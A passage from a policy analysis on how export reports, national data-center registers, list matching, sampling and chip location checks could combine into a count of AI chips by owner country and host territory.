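The other half of the November rule produces something close to a count by user, but only for China and other countries under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. Anyone who sends advanced chips to a data center outside the United States now needs a license if they know that the data center provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies with head offices or ultimate parents in those places. The National Law Review calculates that 758 H100s or four GB300 racks would exceed this threshold.

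Aolani's planned cluster for ByteDance would total about 1.3 billion TPP, 108 times the threshold. The rule applies regardless of the data center's location or nationality, and it has no exception for sites that American companies operate. If Oracle rented a large cluster in Johor to a Chinese company, it would need a license for that use even though its suppliers needed none to deliver the chips.

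Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) gives February 17, 2027 as the deadline for having the license, not just applying for it. The applications could give BIS its first systematic data on how much computing Chinese companies rent abroad, but they would leave out anyone who stopped the service or decided not to apply.

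Suppliers must also ask foreign data centers how they screen their customers and who ultimately owns those customers. If a data center won't answer, BIS presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use, unless the supplier resolves the doubt first. The answers stay in the supplier's files until BIS asks for them. They show whether a customer is Chinese, but a data center has no reason to list its American or Emirati customers.

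Under one exception, a data center may provide computing to Chinese companies without a license if they use it only to recommend products or content, such as by ranking videos. The supplier must then give BIS the customer's name, the amount of TPP and the screening it has done, Katten explains. These filings would be very useful for counting chips by user, since much of ByteDance's business is ranking videos. Katten also warns that the explanatory part of the rule seems to contradict the exception by requiring a license after 90 days, and recommends checking with BIS before relying on it.

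The records may be less complete than the rule suggests, partly because BIS has given companies a reason to withhold information. BIS now says an existing control already required a license when a Chinese company used more than half of a foreign data center's computing, and it encourages companies that broke this requirement to disclose the violation. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes BIS as writing that the control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments addressed to Chinese companies. A cloud company that rented to ByteDance in good faith in 2025 could therefore incriminate itself by accurately reporting its customers. Morrison Foerster calls several of BIS's claims contestable.

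A court could also strike down part of the rule. WilmerHale points out that BIS used to advise that export rules did not cover providing computing power, since the provider ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, but Congress has not passed it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about issuing it. The monthly reports look safer than the remote-access provisions because they concern physical shipments, which BIS has regulated for decades.

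### Malaysia's missing list of importers

The monthly reports contain the information the Malaysian government has been asking for. On December 1, 2026, the day the first reports were due in Washington, Johari Abdul Ghani, Malaysia's minister for investment, trade and industry, told Parliament, "We do not even know who is importing these chips." He had asked the United States for a list of companies importing Nvidia's AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysian officials want the list for a public registry and to check whether anyone later sends the equipment abroad.

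Johari's statement is surprising at first, because every arriving server needs a customs declaration that names the importer. But the right declarations are probably hard to pick out, since AI servers share a product code with ordinary ones. Officials would have to read the descriptions of the goods, which may give only a server maker's model number. The importer may also be a freight company or a landlord acting for a tenant.

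The US government may not share the list. Export law keeps information from license applications confidential unless the government decides that releasing it is in the national interest, and the monthly reports would probably be treated the same way. A public registry makes the request harder to grant, because the companies would regard their purchases as trade secrets. An agreement between governments could solve this by letting Malaysia's officials see the reports without publishing them.

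Malaysia is also preparing to collect the information itself. Johari announced on November 12 that a law would require data centers to disclose their electricity consumption and the number of GPUs they import. Officials could then check the declared number of GPUs against a site's power use. The Digital Ministry expects to put a data center bill before Parliament in 2027, if the government approves it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026).

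The planned disclosure will cover only GPUs that are subject to US export controls, Johari told a Malaysian newspaper. That would presumably exclude chips from Chinese makers. It might also exclude Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, which aren't GPUs, if the final text uses that term, as Johari has. The American companies' chips are subject to US controls in the sense that BIS has jurisdiction over them, but their suppliers don't need a license to deliver them to Malaysia. If lawmakers write "requires a US license", Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle would have nothing to declare.

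A rule based on imports would also miss chips already in the country, unless operators had to report their existing stock. A count of GPUs that doesn't specify the chip models would be a poor measure of computing power.

Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the newspaper that colocation operators may know little about who ultimately uses the computing. Most operators have also signed confidentiality agreements with their customers. Tan recommended a secure, confidential reporting channel as the first step. The ministry says it doesn't yet have details of operators' Chinese customers, and it is still checking Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, with other agencies.

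Since July 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export, transship or move high-performance US chips through the country. The permits cover departures, while the US reports cover only arrivals. A cloud company that moves its own racks from Johor to Tokyo should apply for a permit, and its application would show how many chips to subtract from BIS's total for Malaysia. The permits won't account for smuggled chips, because smugglers won't apply.

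### Singapore's figure for chips in use

Singapore's government, unlike Malaysia's, claims to know how many chips stay in the country. It puts the share at about 1% of Nvidia's chips, although 22% of Nvidia's sales were once billed there. The figure goes back to a February 2025 reply in Parliament, in which Tan See Leng, a trade minister, said that products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue. He added that most of them were for large companies and the Singapore government.

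One percent of Nvidia's fiscal 2025 revenue was $1.3 billion, enough to buy about 33,000 H100s at $40,000 each. This probably overestimates the AI chips delivered that year, because Tan gave 1% as an upper limit and Nvidia's revenue includes gaming cards and other products. The 1% figure also covers sales over a period, not the total number of chips in Singapore. It doesn't separate American owners from Singaporean ones either, and AWS, Google and Microsoft all run cloud regions there.

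A criminal case a few weeks later showed the limits of this tracking. Singapore charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would end up using the servers, which may have contained Nvidia chips. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister at the time, said that Dell and Supermicro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore and that the servers had then gone to Malaysia. He said the authorities did not know for certain whether they had stayed there. After a tip-off, Singapore could use police powers to trace the servers through its own territory, but it could not see what was in Malaysia's data centers.

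Singapore is one of the five countries in the November rule, so the US government will now receive its own account of American companies' new chips there. The two governments could check Singapore's figure against that account.

### The European Union's data center reports

The European Union has the most systematic register of data centers, but it built the register to track energy use. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 and a supplementary regulation of 2024, the owner or operator of any data center with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment must report to a European database every year. Sites that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt.

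The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to include any AI cluster that matters. Each Blackwell chip and its share of the other equipment use about 2.1 kilowatts, so 500 kilowatts would support roughly 240 chips, or 600 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten's minimum for reliable detection by satellite is about 17 times the threshold.

For each site, the database holds the owner and operator, the municipality, the type of data center and the month it began operating. It also holds the installed power of the computing equipment, the electricity that the equipment and the whole site each used over the year, and figures for water, waste heat and renewable energy. Installed power is a better input for the power calculation than a count of fans on a roof, because an inspector could divide it by the power per chip without guessing the site's PUE.

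However, the database has no field for accelerators. Operators report server capacity, but that figure comes from a standard test of processors, memory and storage, so it doesn't show how many GPUs a site has. An entry of 26 megawatts for Nscale's building at Sines would be consistent with either the 12,600 GB300s Nscale announced or a building full of ordinary servers.

Chip ownership is just as hard to determine from the directive's data. Data centers report their owner and operator, which at a colocation site is the landlord. A hall that Microsoft rents in Frankfurt would appear under a German or American property company, with its power use mixed with that of the other tenants. The entry would identify the owner of the chips only where Microsoft, Google, Amazon or Meta runs the whole building.

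The reports are due by May 15 and cover the previous calendar year, so a cluster that starts up in January 2026 may not enter the database until May 2027. Norway isn't an EU member, so the requirement doesn't automatically apply to Nscale's site at Narvik.

The European Commission publishes totals by country and keeps the entries for individual data centers confidential, but national authorities can see the data for their own territory. Germany, for example, could within days use it to list the sites for a declaration, with the power and operator of each. It would then have to ask every operator which chips were inside and who owned them, and EU law doesn't yet oblige operators to answer.

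## How could these records be combined into a count by country?

No single record gives both the owner and the location of every AI chip, but a table with a row for each owner nationality and a column for each territory could combine the partial records. Each cell would hold the number of chips that companies from one country own in one territory, such as the number that US companies own in Malaysia.

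### What the totals can show

The smallest useful version has two rows and two columns. In an invented world of 100 chips, American companies own 70 chips, and 75 chips are in the United States:

| Owner | In the United States | Abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | ? | ? | 70 |
| Other | ? | ? | 30 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The records could be combined in a table with a row for each company and a column for each country. Sales data supply the row totals, as in Epoch AI's estimates of who owns the chips. Host governments' records would supply the column totals, but few governments have counted the chips, so estimates from customs data have to be used for now. Monthly US export reports supply individual cells for new chips in five countries, and occasional company statements, such as Microsoft's about the UAE, supply others.

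Even if only the totals are known, each cell has a lower and an upper limit:

lowest possible = the larger of 0 and (row total + column total − grand total)

highest possible = the smaller of the row total and the column total

For American chips abroad, the row total is 70 and the column total is 25. Since 70 + 25 − 100 = −5, the lower limit is 0, and the upper limit is 25. Both extremes fit all the totals:

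| | American chips in the US | American chips abroad | Other chips in the US | Other chips abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest American chips abroad | 70 | 0 | 5 | 25 |
| Most American chips abroad | 45 | 25 | 30 | 0 |

The totals are therefore consistent with American companies owning none of the chips outside the United States, or all of them.

Now suppose that one host country has 12 of the 25 chips abroad and a report shows that American companies own 6 of those 12. American companies then own at least 6 chips abroad, and at most 19 if they also own all 13 chips in the other countries. The range narrows from 0–25 to 6–19. Its width falls by 12, the number of chips in the host country, and would have fallen by 12 however many of those chips were American. Governments that want a better count should therefore start with the countries that hold the most chips.

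The real monthly reports leave out older chips, so a report of 6 American chips delivered to the host would narrow the range only to 6–25. The lower limit would hold only if none of those 6 chips had left.

The United States could also work out the number of American-owned chips abroad from home. If American companies own 70 chips and 75 chips are in the United States, the difference is 70 − 75 = −5. This difference always equals the number of American-owned chips abroad minus the number of foreign-owned chips in the United States. If American officials counted 20 foreign-owned chips at home, 15 American-owned chips would have to be abroad. The officials would not learn which countries those chips were in, and an error of 3 in either total would shift the answer by 3.

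Epoch AI estimates that the five largest US companies owned about 14.2 million of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The customs-based estimate of 72% in the United States leaves about 5.6 million elsewhere, so the five companies had between 0 and 5.6 million abroad. Chinese companies owned about 1 million, and Epoch AI thinks most of those are probably in China, which lowers the upper limit to roughly 4.6 million. Microsoft's confirmed chips in the UAE raise the lower limit to 6,800.

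The lower limit is probably much higher for all American companies together, including the smaller ones. The United States has 72% of the world's AI computing on its territory, and each percentage point that American companies own above that means at least 200,000 H100-equivalents abroad. If they owned 80%, at least 1.6 million would have to be abroad. Nobody has published the share they own, though, and Epoch AI puts many smaller owners in an "Other" group without a full breakdown.

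The totals are also uncertain. Errors in Epoch AI's figures for different owners can be related, since an overestimate of Nvidia's total sales would raise the figures for all the big buyers. Epoch AI also leaves smuggled chips out of its main figures for China, so a chip smuggled from Malaysia to Shanghai may count toward the wrong owner and territory. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty with commentary, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that smugglers have taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s to China.

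To get a single number, analysts could assume that American companies spread their chips across countries in the same proportions as everyone else. In the world of 100 chips, that gives 70 × 25 ÷ 100 = 17.5 American chips abroad. The true number is probably lower, since companies tend to build at home. Analysts could replace the assumption one company at a time with estimates from company accounts, such as the 130,000 to 230,000 H100-equivalents for Oracle. These numbers may be good enough for research, but analysts could not use them to detect a company that had quietly done something unusual.

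### Matching two lists

Lists of actual chips could replace the ranges with counts. The parties to an agreement might proceed like this:

1. They fix a date, such as June 30, and a minimum size for the sites they will count.
2. Each company lists its chips at every site, at home and abroad, with model and serial number, and files the list with the government of its home country.
3. Each host government separately lists the chips on its territory, using operators' declarations and its own checks.
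4. An inspection body matches the sites first and then the serial numbers.
5. It investigates the differences, and the corrected list becomes the starting count.

Even matching the sites would take some work. A cloud company may list a site by the name of its cloud region, while the host may list it by the landlord's address, so both should give map coordinates.

The draft treaty would give each state 120 days to hand over a register of every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, a threshold that a single server with eight Blackwell chips would exceed. The register would list the chips' location, type, quantity and, where available, serial numbers, and states would update it every 90 days. An appendix sets a slower timetable, with sites above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. This order suits a count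 because a few large sites hold most of the chips. Microsoft's installed chips in the UAE would be in the second group.

American companies have no general duty to compile such lists for the US government. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the government's export records show cumulative shipments, not what is on site. They mention one program for approved foreign data centers that required inventory logs and reports twice a year. The November 2026 export rule abolished that program, according to The National Law Review.

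Some chips would fit neither list neatly without further rules:

- **Rented chips.** Nscale should put the chips at Sines on the owner's list, and Microsoft should report them separately as rented, which gives inspectors another record to compare. Where a company keeps its own chips in a rented hall, the landlord could at least report the tenant's name and power use.
- **Joint ventures.** Epoch AI assigns owners informally and acknowledges that outside investors will own part of some sites it credits to one company, such as Meta's planned Hyperion data center. An agreement could assign each chip to the partner that controls access to it, and record the other partners' shares in a separate field. Splitting the chips 50:50 would work for the totals but not for a list of serial numbers.
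- **Chips in transit.** With a three-month lag between sale and operation, about 4 million H100-equivalents were not yet running at the end of 2025. That is not far short of the 5.6 million outside the United States, so chips in factories, warehouses and planes need a column of their own. The draft treaty requires 14 days' notice of any transfer and has the sending and receiving states coordinate on routing and receipt. The sender could keep a chip on its list until the receiver confirms its arrival.
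- **Retired chips.** Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as a working one until officials certify its destruction. This stops a state from writing off chips that it has really moved.

Some serial numbers would change between updates because technicians replace chips. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs at an American supercomputing center, where technicians replaced about 0.45% of the chips per year. At that rate, a company with 200,000 chips abroad would replace about 220 in the 90 days between updates. A few hundred unfamiliar serial numbers would be normal, but several thousand would need another explanation.

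An investigation of a hypothetical site in Malaysia might find that the American owner lists 10,000 chips, Malaysia lists 9,900, and 9,750 serial numbers appear on both lists.

| Listed only by | Chips | What inspectors find |
|---|---|---|
| The owner | 180 | Still in a customs warehouse on June 30 |
| The owner | 50 | Sent to Taiwan for repair |
| The owner | 20 | No explanation |
| Malaysia | 120 | Property of another tenant in the same building |
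| Malaysia | 30 | Replacements that the owner had not yet recorded |

The corrected count for the site is 9,750 + 30 = 9,780 American chips. Another 180 go in the column for chips in transit, 50 go under Taiwan, and the last 20 remain unresolved.

### What published proposals say about chips held abroad

Several detailed proposals for verifying AI agreements give little guidance on chips that a company from one country owns in another. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* would have countries report "their data centers" that house AI chips and keep a registry of each chip's owner and location. Inspectors would check a random sample. The chapter on locating chips does not explain whether a Microsoft data center in Abu Dhabi would count as America's or the UAE's. It leans toward counting by territory, since it argues that concentrating chips in fewer places would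 help mainly because of the chips' location, regardless of who owns or uses them.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* would make organizations responsible for declaring the large clusters they own or use. Microsoft would therefore have to declare its cluster in Abu Dhabi, but the framework does not settle which government would answer for the declaration. The paper calls for commitments from every state that hosts large-scale computing, because a host could misuse the chips or rent them to a party to the agreement. It also discusses how to assign blame if a customer breaks the rules on a cloud company's chips. The cloud company or the host government should normally notice before foreign inspectors do, so its failure to report the violation could be a sign that it was involved.

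In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the article on chips requires each state to register clusters "within their jurisdiction", while the appendix has each country search "within its borders". If jurisdiction includes a state's companies abroad, both the United States and the UAE would have to register Microsoft's chips in Abu Dhabi. If it ends at the border, only the UAE would. Neither the article nor the appendix has a rule for the overlap.

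The answer also affects how the treaty's withdrawal rules would apply. A state that leaves would have to remove all its large clusters "from its territory" or disable them permanently. If the United States left, this wording would cover Google's chips in Nebraska but not Microsoft's in Abu Dhabi. If the UAE left, it would have to remove or disable chips that belong to an American company. The commentary also mentions, without adopting it, the idea of putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner's state withdrew. Under that arrangement, American companies could lose their chips abroad if the United States left the treaty.

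The work from 2026 hasn't filled the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten sorted the measures in eight proposals into categories. Seven of the proposals include a registry of chip locations, but no category covers chips that one country's companies hold in another. Their study deals with technical feasibility, so it leaves out sovereignty and how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how to monitor what chips are doing, assuming that the vast majority have already been located.

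*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that a registry could start with transfer reports from only six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Oracle's Nvidia chips would still appear in Nvidia's reports. But five of the six companies are American, so a government that doubts American records would find the registry hard to accept.

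### How a state could hide chips in the gap

If the parties accepted only totals, a state could explain missing chips by claiming they were abroad. In the world of 100 chips, between 6 and 19 American chips are abroad. If the true number were 6, the United States could claim it was 19 and keep 13 undeclared chips at home, and nobody could prove it wrong without counts from the other host countries. With the real figures, the range for the five companies is about 4.6 million H100-equivalents wide, so a hidden cluster of 100,000 would be only about 2% of it. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site of that size would be difficult but cannot be ruled out.

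Matching countries' lists makes it much harder for a state to hide chips by claiming they are abroad. The state would have to name a site in another country, and the chips would be missing from that country's list unless the host agreed to confirm the false entry. The state could also claim the chips were in transit, so a deadline for confirming arrival would help. A company might try to show inspectors the same chips at two sites. Using one date for the whole count and visiting nearby sites on the same day would make this harder.

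China would have good reason to doubt lists from American companies, since the US government can give those companies orders. The draft treaty assumes this kind of distrust, so the United States and China would each run their own checks, and inspectors could examine samples of manufacturers' and distributors' sales records.

Production records could also help, because they give the grand total in the table without relying on the owner or the host. TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the special memory they use. If these records showed 100 chips and all the declarations together covered 90, the parties would know that 10 were missing, but not who had them. China may not consider Taiwanese and South Korean companies neutral, but companies in several countries would have to cooperate to falsify the total.

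In one respect, China can check American chips abroad more easily than American chips in Texas, because a third government also has a record of them. The United States would have a harder time checking Huawei's chips. Their designer and most of their owners and sites are in China, so there may be no foreign record to compare.

### Sampling

Inspectors can test a long list by checking a small random sample of it. If *m* is the share of listed chips that are missing and *n* is the number checked, then:

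chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − m)^n

If 5% of the chips are missing, checking 60 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1% are missing, inspectors need to check about 300 for the same chance. These sample sizes are nearly the same for a list of 10,000 chips and a list of a million. Travel is the expensive part, because inspectors have to sample from all of a company's sites in case the missing chips are all from one of them.

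A sample drawn from the list cannot include a chip that the owner left off it, so inspectors should also choose chips in the racks and look for their serial numbers on the list. This would catch undeclared chips at declared sites, but finding an undeclared building would still require satellite images, import figures or an informant.

Serial numbers are also easy to fake. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle AI servers to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald describe, the scheme involved replacing the servers with non-working replicas that carried the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, and one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present and testing whether the equipment runs. A stronger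 test is to verify the chip's identity using the secret cryptographic key built into it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections as possible today, but they are labor-intensive and can't be continuous. To avoid some of the travel, Avellar and Grunewald propose that officials pick chips at random from a registry and order the owners to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. The short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from another continent in time. An agreement that included China would need to use the inspection body's offices instead. The replacement rate of 0.45% suggests that removing a few chips would disrupt little, but that figure comes from older models, and removing one chip from a rack that links 72 may interrupt more work.

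### Location checks built into chips

A chip can also help show where it is. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with its secret key, and the server measures the delay. Given the speed of signals in optical fiber, a reply after 2 milliseconds means the chip is within about 200 kilometers of the server. The software would cost less than $1 million to develop, and the network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, according to estimates that Avellar and Grunewald cite. That yearly cost would buy half a rack to two and a half racks at the price Aolani expected to pay. Researchers have already built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which is expected to appear first on Blackwell chips.

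Distance doesn't always identify the country, because many data centers are close to a border. Some of Johor's are less than 50 kilometers from Singapore, which adds at most half a millisecond to a signal's round trip, and ordinary network delays can be longer than that. The embassy test has the same weakness, since a truck can get from Singapore to Kuala Lumpur in an afternoon. Either method could identify the country with much more confidence for a site in the middle of Saudi Arabia.

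The checks don't work on chips that are switched off, so they would miss chips in warehouses or in transit. A cheater could make a chip seem farther away by delaying its replies, or closer by using a faster connection than the inspectors had assumed. Anyone who extracted a chip's key could answer for it from another country. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers existing chips probably insecure against the most capable states, and estimates that more secure ones would take at least two years to develop. It also describes adding a separate secure processor to existing chips, and says this processor might take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install.

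A successful check would show which chip replied and roughly where it was, but not who owned it, so inspectors would still need a registry to put the chip in the right row of the table. Nvidia's system would also leave out Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, unless those companies built similar systems.

The US Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would make the Commerce Department require location checks for exported AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last senator whose approval was needed agreed on December 3, 2026, to attach the act to the annual defense bill. Congress still has to pass the defense bill. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a supporter, wants each chip that leaves the country to be "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

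An international count based on a rule that covers only exports would be one-sided, since most American chips never leave the United States. China might also see the rule as surveillance. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, had hidden security weaknesses. An agreement would probably require that both sides inspect the servers that do the measuring and that chips be checked in Texas as well as in Malaysia.

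### Objections from companies and host countries

Companies would object that a list of every site and chip reveals their plans to competitors. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* argues that information about who owns which chips is much less sensitive than information about what the chips are doing, because a competitor cannot use a list of data centers the way it could use a stolen model. Each government could also load its list into a computer that both sides had examined and that would release only the entries that failed to match. The public might see only national totals. The draft treaty's commentary cites the IAEA, whose staff must not disclose industrial secrets they learn at work.

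An enemy could also use the list to choose military targets. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats this danger as hypothetical and notes that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Iran has since attacked Amazon's data centers in the Gulf. It found the buildings without such a list, so the addresses of large sites may not be much of a secret. The number of chips in each building would be more useful to an attacker who wanted to do the most damage with a few drones. That is a good reason to keep site-level figures confidential, as the 1991 START treaty did with the coordinates of nuclear weapons sites.

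Host governments might object to foreign inspectors, or to an American list of chips in their country that looks like a claim to control them. An agreement could state that listing a chip gives no rights over it, and host officials could accompany the inspectors. Some hosts would also gain information they lack. Malaysia, for example, would learn about the American companies' chips on its territory.

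Those replies may not persuade every host country, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal and sovereignty problems might stop an agreement before technical limits do. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the United States could trace chips through foreign companies without formal cooperation from those companies' governments. But a host country doesn't have to be a full party to an agreement. Taiwan, for example, never joined the IAEA's current system as a state, but it lets the agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an arrangement with the United States.

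If a host country still refused, the owner's list would be the only evidence of the chips there. In the 100-chip example, the American companies' records would still show 6 chips in the host country that has 12, but nobody could confirm that the other 6 belonged to other owners. The range for American chips abroad would again be 6 to 25.
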